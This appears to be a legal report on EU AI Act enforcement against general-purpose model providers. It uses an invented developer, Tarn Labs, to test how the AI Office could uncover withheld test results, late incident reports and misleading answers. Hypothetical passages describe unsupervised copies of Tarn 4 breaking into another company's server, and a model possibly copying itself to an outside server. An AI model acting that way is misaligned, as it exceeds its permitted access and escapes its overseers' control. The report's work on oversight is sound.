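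The wider reading fits the text better for incorrect and misleading statements than for incomplete ones, because without a question it is hard to say what a complete answer would have contained.

The Office can avoid much of this uncertainty by sending Tarn a formal request to confirm the important statements in its Model Report. If Tarn repeats a false statement, point (b) clearly applies. If Tarn corrects it, the Office learns the truth but may struggle to fine Tarn for the original statement. It could still fine Tarn under point (a) if the false report showed that Tarn had breached a duty under the Act.

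Informal communications probably carry less legal risk. GE had also understated its plans in a call, in emails and in draft notifications, but the Commission treated these as background and fined GE only for the formal notification. False remarks to the AI Office's technical staff might likewise matter more as evidence of what a company knew than as infringements themselves.

### Reporting only the weakest test run

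Tarn gives its model, Tarn 4, the same hacking exercise five times. The model fails four times and succeeds once. Tarn reports one of the failures as the result.

If the Office had requested the results of the exercise, this answer would be incomplete and misleading under point (b). A single success may matter more than four failures, because it shows that the model can carry out the attack. If the result appeared only in the Model Report, the Commission would have to rely on the wider reading of point (b), or argue under point (a) that Tarn had not properly evaluated the model as Article 55 requires.

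The Commission would have to prove that the successful run took place before Tarn answered, that it changed the assessment of the risk, and that Tarn knew or must have known about it. The run logs and staff messages would be the obvious evidence.

Tarn's best defence is that the successful run was invalid, perhaps because someone had left a password in the test files. This defence would be much more convincing if Tarn had reported the run and explained the problem. Sigma-Aldrich said it had left out iCap because the project concerned packaging and not products, but it had never told the European Commission it was making this distinction. The Commission cited an earlier decision that companies may not select facts according to their own interpretation.

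The same reasoning applies to the three tests that Tarn discarded before release. Leaving them out of the Model Report might not be an infringement if they really were faulty, but telling the Office that they never took place would be one.

### Never running a test that might cause alarm

Tarn's staff suspect that Tarn 4 could copy itself to an outside server. They decide not to test this, because a bad result would delay the release.

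Point (b) is of little use here because Tarn has no result to withhold, and the duty to provide all available information does not cover information that does not exist. If the Office asks whether Tarn ran the test, Tarn can correctly answer "no". Tarn would be in more trouble if it wrote that it had "found no evidence" of the ability without mentioning that it had not tested for it.

The Commission would normally need to use point (a). It would have to show that the Article 55 duty to carry out state-of-the-art evaluation required such a test at the time, and that Tarn was at least negligent in not running one. Evidence that other developers already used a similar test would help, as would a message in which Tarn's staff explained why they did not want to know the answer.

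Tarn could reply that no reliable test existed or that its other tests covered the risk. This defence is strong because AI testing is a young science and experts often disagree about methods. A developer that avoids a worrying test may therefore be harder to punish than one that runs the test and hides the result.

### A late report

Tarn reports the attack on the hospital supplier on 11 September, within the Code's deadline. The Office later discovers that a customer had complained in August.

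A late incident report falls under point (a), as a breach of Article 55. The Commission would have to establish when Tarn knew enough to report and show that the delay after that was undue. Missing the Code's deadline would be useful evidence. That deadline can start running before a company has confirmed the link, so how Tarn's staff reacted to the complaint in August could decide the case.

Tarn's best defence is that it receives many vague complaints and investigated this one promptly. Records of who read the complaint and what they did next would support that defence. An August email in which an engineer wrote "this looks like our model" would badly damage it.

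A late answer to a formal request is easier to prove, because the request contains a deadline and missing it is a failure to comply under point (b). Tarn would have to explain why it could not meet the deadline, and its explanation would be stronger if it had asked for more time.

A late report also differs from a false answer in how long the infringement lasts, which the Commission must consider when it sets a fine. In merger cases, the Commission treats false information as an infringement that occurs when the company submits it. A missing report is more naturally an infringement that continues until the company submits the report. A company that discovers an incident it should already have reported therefore has a good reason to report it immediately.

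### Heavy redaction

The Office asks for Tarn's internal report on the hospital supplier attack. Tarn sends 60 pages, with 45 of them blacked out.

The redactions are unlikely to mislead the Office, which can see that text is missing. The reply may still be incomplete under point (b), and here the AI Act goes further than merger law. The Commission would have to show that its request covered the redacted passages and that Tarn had no legal reason to withhold them.

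Commercial secrecy would be a weak reason for redacting information, since the Office must keep the information confidential. Tarn would do better to rely on a law that prohibits disclosure, on the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice or, in limited circumstances, on its right not to incriminate itself. It should identify each redaction and give the reason for it.

Broad claims of legal privilege can lose credibility. Merck and Sigma-Aldrich claimed that privilege protected all or part of about 43,000 documents, then reduced the number in stages to 7,980. The official responsible for procedural rights found several claims implausible. The Commission did not fine the companies separately for this, but it refused to count their conduct as cooperation that might reduce the fine.

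If Tarn had redacted its Model Report instead, the Commission would have a weaker case, because the limits on redacting that report come from the Code. The Office's simplest response would be to request the full version under Article 91.

### A public statement that contradicts the confidential file

Tarn tells customers that Tarn 4 can find and exploit software flaws "without human help", but replies to a formal request from the Office that the model needs expert guidance at every stage.

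The contradiction does not show which statement is false. If Tarn misled the Office, point (b) applies. If Tarn exaggerated to its customers and told the Office the truth, point (b) probably does not apply. Point (b) does not specify who must receive the false information, but its context suggests that it means information supplied to the Commission. Other laws, such as those on misleading advertising, might still apply to what Tarn told its customers.

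The merger cases show that a company's statements to others can be useful evidence. WhatsApp's announcement cast doubt on what Facebook had told the Commission two years earlier, and GE's letters to customers contradicted its notification. To use Tarn's advertisement in the same way, the Commission would need to show that the advertisement and Tarn's answer to the Office concerned the same version of the model at around the same time. It would also need internal evidence, such as test results, to show that the answer was wrong.

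Tarn could argue that the model had improved since Tarn replied, that customers used it with additional tools, or that "without human help" was a sales phrase and not a technical finding. Tarn would need dates and test records to support the first argument. In Facebook's case, the matching technology already existed when the company denied that it could match accounts.

### A company that does not know what its agents did

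Tarn leaves 200 copies of Tarn 4 working on a software project over a weekend. One copy breaks into another company's server. Tarn's logs record the intrusion, but nobody reads them. A month later, the Office formally asks whether Tarn's models have entered any outside systems without permission. Tarn answers that they have not.

The answer is incorrect under point (b), so the dispute would be about fault. The merger cases provide only limited guidance, because employees knew the relevant facts in each case. None settles whether a company "cannot be unaware" of something that only its software has recorded.

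The Commission's best argument is that a diligent company considers all the information available to it, and the logs were available to Tarn. A company that lets AI agents work unsupervised can expect to be required to check what they did. The Commission could also use point (a) if the intrusion was a serious incident, because Article 55 requires developers to keep track of such incidents as well as report them. The Code's reporting deadline starts only when the company learns of the incident, so Tarn could benefit from not reading its logs if the Commission relied on that deadline alone.

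Tarn would have a good defence if it had searched the logs carefully and missed the intrusion among millions of ordinary entries. Adding "to the best of our knowledge" would not be enough. GE's lawyer signed a declaration containing almost the same words, and the Commission still found GE negligent. Tarn should tell the Office which logs it searched, how it searched them and which it did not search, so the Office can decide whether to ask for the rest.

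## How suspicions about a developer reach the Office

In each of the three merger cases, something outside the company's filings exposed the false information. The AI Office also needs outside signals, because a developer is unlikely to reveal what it has left out of its reports.

The Commission can question developers without first receiving a flag. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October 2026 that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten developers with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A flag is more useful for deciding what to ask. In the invented example of Tarn Labs, a flag could prompt the Commission to ask about the three cyber tests the developer discarded.

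### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the 60 members of its scientific panel on 1 June 2026, for renewable two-year terms. Most work in academia, and the others work in public-sector organisations, independent research or civil society, according to the Commission. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out the panel's rules. Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. At least four-fifths of members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the panel's secretariat, so the panel is more independent of developers than of the Office.

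The panel's formal way of raising a suspicion is a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send one if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

- a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level";
- a general-purpose model meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk.

The alert must give the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. It must also include any other information the panel considers relevant, which may include information its members gathered themselves. The panel needs only a "reason to suspect", so it does not have to prove its case before it alerts the Office.

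Any member may start preparing an alert, but a simple majority of the whole panel must support it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, so failing to vote usually has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, in which members who do not object count as agreeing. The implementing regulation leaves open whether the panel could adopt an alert this way. Members receive payment only for tasks the Office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently receive only expenses.

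The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which it can also use to correct or withdraw an alert. The Office may ask for more information. Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to act.

If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission may then use its powers over the provider, or designate the model as having systemic risk if it is not already classified that way. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The implementing regulation does not expressly require the Office to give the panel its reasons.

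### An alert about hidden facts

The panel cannot issue a qualified alert on the ground that a developer concealed information. If its members suspect that Tarn left bad results out of its Model Report, then to issue one they have to argue that Tarn 4 is dangerous or that the Office has misclassified it.

Suppose independent researchers show that Tarn 4 can break into a company's network without human help, but Tarn wrote in its published summary that the model needs expert guidance. The panel could argue that this ability poses a concrete risk across the EU, and cite the summary as a sign that Tarn either missed the danger or hid it. If the panel suspected that Tarn had understated the training computation of a smaller model, it could argue instead that the model met the conditions in Article 51.

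Some kinds of concealment would fit neither ground. Tarn might have reported an incident three weeks late, after fixing the fault that caused it. That could breach Article 55, but the panel would struggle to describe a risk that still existed. Its members could still mention the matter to the Office informally, but the deadline that comes with an alert would not apply.

Having to argue from risk can help, because an alert about a dangerous ability could lead to a test sooner than an accusation of dishonesty would. The Office has to request information before an evaluation only if the evaluation is meant to check compliance.

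### No known alert by December 2026

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to use alerts to monitor models during the year before its full powers began. But the panel did not exist until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

No qualified alert was publicly known by 4 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work since October and does not mention one. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the panel had not used the procedure. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal confidential information, but the rules do not explicitly require it to announce alerts.

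The panel had already influenced an investigation by simpler means. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, it contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. This required no formal finding of risk but, unlike an alert, it depended on the Office wanting the panel's help.

### How the panel can ask for documents

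The panel can ask the Commission to send a developer a request for information under Article 91, but it cannot demand documents itself. The rapporteur, who is the panel member leading the task, applies to the Commission with the support of at least a third of the members, or 20 out of 60.

The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information, and that the application covers no more than the task requires. The Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete application and must give reasons if it refuses. It reports regularly to the AI Board on the applications and its decisions. The European Commission's rules allow the Office to withhold the provider's documents from the rapporteur if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

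These rules protect trade secrets but make it harder for the panel to investigate a suspicion by itself. Officials appoint the rapporteur, so members who begin an alert on their own initiative may need the Office's cooperation to apply for documents. Only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may read what the provider sends, and only for a limited time. If those three people found evidence against Tarn, at least 28 colleagues who had not seen the evidence would have to vote for the alert.

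The application also has to explain why the panel needs particular documents. A member who suspects that Tarn discarded some tests could easily justify asking for the complete list of tests on Tarn 4, which is short. A request for all of Tarn's internal messages about testing would probably fail, even though those messages might show why Tarn discarded any tests.

### Complaints from companies that build on a model

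A downstream provider is a company that offers an AI system built on a general-purpose model, such as a firm that uses Tarn 4 in its accounting software. Under Article 89(2), it may complain to the Commission that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. This ground is much broader than the two grounds for a qualified alert because it covers duties unrelated to systemic risk, such as those on copyright.

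The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out the procedure. The complaining company fills in and signs a form in any official EU language and emails it. It must explain why it counts as a downstream provider, give reasons for its complaint and include enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. The Commission encourages it to attach evidence.

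The Commission promises to examine the information and keep the complaint confidential. It will tell the company if the complaint is ineligible or outside the Office's remit. It does not promise to open an investigation or reach a decision by a particular date.

Downstream companies can notice problems that the Office would miss, because they use the model every day and receive information from its developer. Tarn might tell the accounting firm that Tarn 4 never opens files outside the folder it was given. If the firm's logs show the model opening other files, the firm can send the Office both Tarn's statement and the logs. The logs would not show whether Tarn knew about the behaviour, but the Office could use them to ask Tarn precise questions about it.

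Complaining may be commercially risky. A company that complains has to identify itself to the Commission. The Commission keeps the complaint confidential, but Tarn might guess who had complained if the Office asked about a problem that only one customer had reported to Tarn. A company that depends on Tarn 4 for its main product therefore has a reason not to complain.

The Office also has a general complaint tool, open to any person or organisation, but it covers only AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* explicitly excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, because it handles complaints under Article 85, which concern systems rather than models. Article 89(2) gives only downstream companies the right to complain about a model's provider.

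The hospital supplier that criminals attacked with Tarn 4 could not use either channel to complain that Tarn had failed to report the attack, because the supplier is not a downstream provider and its complaint concerns a duty attached to the model. It could still write to the Office informally, and the Office may investigate on its own initiative.

### Whistleblowers

The Office launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a provider. These include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). Staff of an outside testing company that Tarn hired would presumably qualify too.

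Insiders can report any violation of the Act, including breaches of the duties on models. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them submit a report and supporting documents anonymously, in any EU language. Through a secure inbox, they can follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their names, which matters because an anonymous claim is hard to assess if nobody can ask the author how they know.

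Anonymity does not help someone whose employer works out who wrote the report. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive prohibits employers from retaliating, for example by dismissal or demotion, against people who had reasonable grounds to believe that the information they reported was true. This protection did not extend to reports about the AI Act until August 2026, about eight months after the tool opened. AIWI, which helps AI insiders find legal advice, notes that people could have been protected earlier if the conduct they reported also broke another EU law that the directive covered.

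Insiders outside Europe are in a harder position. Many employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where an EU law may do little to protect them from an American employer. AIWI suggests that some could qualify for protection by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, but that they need a lawyer's advice to find out.

The Office also has to avoid exposing an insider through its own questions. Suppose an engineer tells it that Tarn discarded three cyber tests on 3 May. If the Office asked about "the three tests of 3 May", Tarn would know that somebody had talked, and perhaps only six people knew the date. The Office could instead ask for every cyber test on Tarn 4, including any that Tarn stopped, repeated or discarded. That question would reveal much less about the source, and Tarn would still have to disclose the three tests or give a false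 or incomplete answer.

An insider may also be wrong. An engineer could see that colleagues had removed three results but not know that the test software was broken. The Office does not have to decide who is right before it asks Tarn for the records.

### Monitoring and press reports

The Office can find grounds for suspicion itself by monitoring providers under Article 89. According to the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), it may investigate on its own initiative, after its monitoring reveals a possible infringement, or at the request of a national market surveillance authority. For example, a national authority examining a hospital's chatbot might find a fault that seems to come from the underlying model and ask the Office to investigate.

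Officials also hold "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In these discussions, they can learn how a company runs its tests and notice when an explanation changes. But the company chooses and prepares the staff who attend, which weakens the dialogues as a source of suspicions.

The Office's main advantage is that it can compare reports from many developers. If four companies report testing whether their models can copy themselves to an outside server and Tarn does not mention such a test, officials can ask why. Nobody outside the Office can make this comparison properly, because the public sees only summaries. Comparing reports is also one of the few ways to notice that a developer never ran a test, since there would be no result for anyone to leak.

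Press reports have no formal status. They start no deadline, and the Office does not have to answer them, but they can prompt an inquiry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) recounts that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after safety incidents that made international headlines. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

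A news story is usually poor evidence of an infringement, because the journalist may have relied on an unnamed source or misunderstood a test. It can still give the Office a date, a model's name or a victim's name to put in a formal request. Coverage also favours certain kinds of problem, so a break-in at a well-known company gets reported, but three tests missing from a confidential document probably do not.

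### Inconsistencies in a developer's documents

Careful reading of a developer's own documents can sometimes raise suspicions. When they release a model, many developers publish a system card that describes its tests and safeguards. The Office can compare this card with the confidential Model Report, while outsiders can compare it with the company's advertising, the model's behaviour and the published summary of the Model Report.

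The table shows some of the differences that a reader might find in Tarn's documents.

| What the reader compares | What looks wrong | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report and system card | Tarn gives the Office a success rate of 12% on a hacking test and publishes a rate of 30% | The model had different tools in the two tests |
| Reported score and test samples | Tarn reports success in 5% of attempts, but two of the five random samples are successes | Chance |
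| Model Report and outside evaluators' report | Tarn writes that the evaluators had 20 days of access, but they count 11 | Technical faults interrupted access |
| Framework and Model Report | Tarn promised quick tests at four points in training and reports two | Training ended early |
| Tarn 4 and its predecessor | The new model is much better at programming but no better at hacking | Tarn removed hacking material from the training data |
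| Incident report and a customer's records | Tarn first suspected a link on 6 September, but a customer complained in August | The complaint was too vague |

A single mismatch is often weak evidence. If Tarn 4 really succeeded in 5% of attempts, two or more successes would appear among five random samples about 2% of the time. But Tarn reported 31 tests, and if all of them had the same success rate, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one such mismatch by luck. The Office should ask for more samples from the test in question, which the Code allows, before it suspects Tarn of lying.

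The lack of improvement at hacking is harder to interpret. Tarn's testers may have made little effort to draw out the model's abilities, perhaps giving it too few attempts or no suitable tools. The low score would then be a genuine result of a poor test. Comparing documents could suggest this, but someone would have to rerun the test to confirm it or rule it out.

These comparisons also reveal a false statement only when the developer is inconsistent. If Tarn gave the same false figure in its Model Report, system card and advertising, the documents would agree. A developer that publishes less is less likely to contradict itself, so a short, consistent system card is not a sign of honesty.

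Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, therefore want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter.

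### What each source could know

The value of a flag depends largely on what its author was in a position to see.

| Source | What it could notice | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Dangerous abilities in published research, and weak reasoning in documents it has access to | Internal results that the developer has not disclosed |
| Downstream company | Behaviour that contradicts the developer's instructions, or unexplained changes in the model | Unreleased versions and internal tests |
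| Insider | Discarded results, warnings from staff and reasons for not running a test | Work by teams that the insider has no contact with |
| AI Office | Gaps between one developer's reports and another's | Facts missing from every document it receives |
| Journalist or independent researcher | Victims' accounts, leaks and the behaviour of released models | Confidential reports and most events inside the company |

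Only an insider is likely to know about Tarn's three discarded tests. But the attack on the hospital supplier left evidence outside Tarn. The supplier, its security consultants and the customer who complained in August each know part of what happened, although none of them can tell when Tarn's staff made the connection.

An independent researcher who finds a dangerous ability in Tarn 4 has no formal channel of their own for reporting it, unless the work involves a professional connection to Tarn. The researcher can publish the finding, contact the Office directly, or approach members of the scientific panel, who can include the finding in an alert. If at least three panel members ask, the chair may also have the secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence from outsiders. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a hearing would suit a researcher with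 a finished paper better than an engineer with a confidential file.

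## Demands for documents and information

A flag gives the AI Office a reason to question a developer, and Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. The Commission can do this without first opening formal proceedings, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for cases against model providers. A demand therefore does not mean that the Commission suspects the developer of wrongdoing.

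### The optional dialogue

The Office usually begins with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice for assessing compliance, with formal powers available if the talks are not enough.

Under Article 91(2), the Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends a request for information, but it can also send the request without one. Article 91 has no rules on how long the dialogue lasts or who attends.

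Inviting a provider to a structured dialogue does have one legal effect, which is to restart the five years that the European Commission normally has to fine an infringement under its procedural rules. A request for information has the same effect. If Tarn Labs gave a false answer on 1 March 2028, the Commission could normally fine it until March 2033. A new request about the same matter in 2031 would restart the five years, but the Commission could not impose a fine after March 2038, however many requests it sent, unless a court case had suspended the period.

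A dialogue can help the Office write a better request. If Tarn's engineers explain that they store every test run in a particular database, the Office can ask for records from that database by name. But Tarn also learns what interests the Office before the Office has the documents. If the Office suspects that a developer is hiding something, it may do better to send the request before holding a dialogue.

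### What the Commission may ask for

The documentation required by Articles 53 and 55 is the easier to demand of the two kinds of material that Article 91 covers. A developer cannot easily refuse by saying that the documentation does not exist, because failing to prepare it would itself be an infringement.

Under the European Commission's current text, any additional information must be "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". For Tarn, such information could include test logs, staff messages about a discarded test or a customer's complaint. The word "necessary" applies most naturally to this additional information, not to the documentation. The Office could therefore ask for all of Tarn's technical documentation as routine supervision, but it should be able to explain why it needs an engineer's messages.

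Article 91 requires only the provider to answer. In merger cases the Commission can also question customers and competitors, but under Article 91 the Office cannot compel answers from the cloud company that hosts a model or the outside team that tested it. The Office could ask the team that tested Tarn 4 to help voluntarily. If the team declined, perhaps because it had signed a confidentiality agreement, the Office could ask Tarn for its correspondence with the team.

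It is less clear whether a provider must create information that does not yet exist. Compiling a table from existing logs is probably part of answering properly. Running a new hacking test would require much more than compiling existing records, and the Act provides separate powers to test models and to order a provider to reduce risks.

### The letter and the reply

In its letter, the Commission must state the purpose of the request, the information required and a deadline, but it does not have to explain what prompted it. This helps the Office protect an insider who reported the developer.

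Article 91 sets no minimum time for answering. Under the procedural rules, the Commission must take all relevant facts and interests into account when it sets a deadline. Time starts to run on the next working day. A provider may ask for an extension, but must do so before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether the delay could harm the investigation.

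Providers must normally send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, the type with the strongest legal standing in the EU. A document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. The Commission can treat a file as not received if the file does not open, contains a virus or has a signature that the Commission cannot verify, but it must first give the sender a chance to fix the problem. A developer that uploads a large archive of logs a few minutes before the deadline therefore risks missing it.

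The provider or its representative must answer the request. The Office can therefore deal with an American or Chinese developer through its representative in the EU, but Article 101 provides for fines on the provider only. If the provider is a company, the people authorised by law or by its statutes to represent it must supply the information on its behalf. A provider remains responsible for what its lawyers send, so Tarn could not blame a law firm for leaving out three tests, even if the firm had made that decision.

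### Whether a provider must answer a "simple" request

EU competition law has two kinds of request for information. A company may ignore a "simple" request, although the Commission can fine it for giving an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission adopts a formal decision requiring the information, the company has to reply. Mondaq describes the same two kinds under the AI Act, but only for the AI systems that the Office supervises under Article 75.

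The first letters to model providers blurred this distinction. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information". A company familiar with competition cases might conclude that it did not have to reply.

Under the current legal text, a model provider must reply to a request for information. Article 91(5) requires the provider to supply the information requested, and the European Commission's text of Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91. Neither article makes an exception for simple requests, and Article 91 has no separate procedure for requesting information by decision. Before the powers began, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's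 *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*.

A provider that ignored one of these letters could still argue that the letter misled it and that it was not negligent. Article 91(4) requires the letter to warn about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not about fines for silence. A letter titled "simple request" with only the required warning would look much like the requests that companies may lawfully ignore in competition cases. This argument would probably fail for a large company with specialist lawyers, but it might reduce the fine. The Commission can prevent the dispute by stating in each letter that the provider must reply.

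The title may also affect whether a provider can challenge a request in court. In competition law, companies can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision demanding information, but they generally cannot challenge a simple request because it does not bind them. An Article 91 letter does bind the provider, which is a good reason to allow a challenge, but no court has yet ruled on this. Suing would not normally suspend the deadline, so Tarn would have to answer before the court ruled or persuade a judge to suspend the deadline.

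### Limits from competition law

Over decades, the EU's courts have set limits on what the Commission may demand from companies it suspects of running cartels. The courts have not decided whether the same limits apply to demands under Article 91 of the AI Act. The limits probably do apply, because they come largely from general principles, such as the right of defence.

In *HeidelbergCement* (C-247/14 P, 2016), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission demand for information from a German cement maker. The Commission may ask only for information it needs to investigate a suspected infringement. It must also explain its suspicions clearly enough for the company to understand the request and for a court to check that the information is necessary. In this case, the Commission sent a very long questionnaire with a vague explanation. It had already been investigating for more than two years,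 so the Court expected it to be more specific about what it suspected.

Article 91 also requires the AI Office to state the purpose of its request, and any additional information it requests must be necessary for assessing compliance. But a cartel investigation starts with a suspected infringement, while the AI Office supervises duties that apply all the time, so it can probably ask how Tarn tests its models without suspecting Tarn of anything. "To assess compliance with the AI Act" would still be a weak explanation for 90 pages of questions, and "to assess whether Tarn evaluated the hacking abilities of Tarn 4 as Article 55 requires" would be much easier to defend. The more specific purpose would also make it harder for Tarn to claim later that it had not realised the hacking tests were important.

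*Orkem* (374/87, 1989) concerned a suspected cartel among plastics makers. The Court held that the Commission could require a company to hand over documents and answer factual questions, even if this helped prove an infringement, but could not force it to give answers that amounted to admitting one. The Court allowed questions about who had attended the meetings but annulled those that required the company to explain the aim of the measures discussed there.

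If the same rule applies to the AI Act, the Office should not ask Tarn, "Why did you hide three failed safety tests from us?" It could ask for the logs of the three tests and every document in which staff recorded a reason for discarding them. It could probably also ask for a technical explanation of what went wrong with the test software. The rule gives little protection to a developer whose staff wrote down their reasons at the time, because the Office can demand those records.

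Communications with lawyers have stronger protection. In *AM & S* (155/79, 1982), the Court held that the Commission could not demand written communications between a company and an independent lawyer about the company's defence, provided the lawyer was entitled to practise in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel* (C-550/07 P, 2010), the Court refused to extend this protection to communications with in-house lawyers.

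Under a strict application of these two judgments, an American developer might have to hand over emails from its own legal department, and perhaps advice from an outside lawyer who could practise only in California. Sending an existing test log to any lawyer would not make it confidential, so the Office could still ask Tarn for the original.

### Trade secrets

A provider has no general right to withhold trade secrets, since Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Office to keep them confidential. The article also limits authorities to requesting data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer worried about a very sensitive document, such as a detailed description of its training methods, could therefore reasonably ask the Office why a summary would not be enough.

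The secrecy is not absolute. If the Commission uses a document in proceedings, it may ask the company that supplied it to:

- identify the business secrets in the document;
- justify each claim;
- provide a version with the secrets removed;
- describe briefly what it removed.

If the company does not do this, the Commission may assume that the document contains no secrets. If the Commission decides to disclose something that the company considers secret, the company has a week to object. The Commission may overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

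One developer's answers could also become evidence against another. Suppose the Commission accuses one of Tarn's rivals of failing to run a test that was already standard in the industry, and uses Tarn's records to show that Tarn ran it. The rival has a right to see the evidence. Under the Commission's procedural rules, a limited number of the rival's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read Tarn's documents in full, but could not show them to the rival's own staff. The Commission may withhold or redact a document in exceptional cases where the harm to Tarn from disclosure would outweigh the rival's need to see it.

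Companies that volunteer documents for these proceedings are treated as agreeing to this kind of access, so a cautious developer might prefer to wait for a formal request, even if it has nothing to hide.

### The first requests, in August 2026

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first requests under Article 91 to 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August, citing a spokesman, that the Commission had already sent the requests.

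The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed the requests, but the Commission does not appear to have published the date it sent them. The best available date is therefore 24 August.

Regnier mentioned more than 30 companies and two main subjects. TVN24 reported that Virkkunen gave approximate numbers for each group in October. Mondaq describes the questions in more detail.

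| | Safety and security | Transparency and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | About 10 developers of the most advanced models | About 20 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content or taken part in informal dialogues |
| Subjects | Safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release | Compliance with EU copyright rules, and the missing summaries of training content |

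Mondaq reports that the second group alone includes more than 30 companies. Virkkunen's two numbers add up to roughly the total Regnier gave, so Mondaq probably mistook the total for the size of that group.

The Commission sent guidance on carrying out outside evaluations along with the safety questions. Virkkunen said advanced models had become harder to assess and good evaluations needed expertise and enough time. The guidance could make later answers easier to judge. For example, a developer that gave its evaluators two days with a model would find it harder to claim that it did not know what the Office expected.

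At first the Commission would not identify the recipients. Regnier said it had sent "simple requests for information" and was still in dialogue with all the companies, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. He may have meant only that the Commission was not accusing anyone. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) describes the requests to the Chinese companies as binding, which fits the text of Article 91.

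Press reports linked the August requests to the summer's hacking incidents. The incidents may have influenced the safety questions, but they do not explain the larger group of letters about copyright and training data. Some recipients of those letters had apparently ignored the Office's informal approaches, so a formal demand was the obvious next step. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests even though they had taken part in dialogue with the Office.

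### A vague question and a precise one

Tarn ran 34 cyber tests on Tarn 4 and reported 31 of them in its Model Report. Suppose the Office suspects that some tests are missing but does not know how many. It could write:

> Please provide all relevant information about the safety of your models and confirm that you have complied with your obligations under the AI Act.

Tarn can easily answer this question without revealing anything. It can decide that three faulty tests are not "relevant", and it can choose which models and dates to cover. The request for confirmation adds little, because Tarn will say it has complied. If Tarn had not complied, the question would also come close to demanding the kind of admission that the Court ruled out in *Orkem*. The question is so broad that Tarn could also challenge it as unnecessary.

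The Office could instead give its purpose as assessing whether Tarn evaluated the hacking abilities of Tarn 4 as Article 55 requires, and write:

> List every test of Tarn 4's ability to find or exploit software flaws that Tarn, or anyone acting for it, started between 11 January and 14 June 2027. Cover all versions of the model, including unreleased ones, and include tests that Tarn stopped, repeated, discarded or considered invalid. For each test, give the date, the version, the tools available to the model and the result of every attempt. Provide the logs, and any document written at the time that records a decision to discard a test. If you cannot provide an item, identify it and explain why. State which records you searched and who searched them.

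To write this request, the Office only needs to know that developers sometimes discard tests, not that these three are missing. The table shows how the wording changes the legal position.

| What Tarn sends | After the vague question | After the precise question |
|---|---|---|
| 31 results, with no mention of the others | Tarn can argue that the other three were not relevant | The answer is incorrect and incomplete |
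| 34 results, but no logs for three of them | Tarn has probably answered | The answer is incomplete unless Tarn explains why the logs are missing |
| "Our testing followed industry practice" | The statement is hard to challenge | Tarn has failed to comply, because this does not answer the question |
| Nothing | Tarn has failed to comply, but can argue that the request was too vague | Tarn has failed to comply and has little to argue |

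The precise question also makes it easier to prove fault. An employee who reads "discarded or considered invalid" and still leaves out three discarded tests can hardly claim to have misunderstood. If Tarn says it overlooked the tests, the last sentence of the request lets the Office check whether Tarn searched the database where the results were stored.

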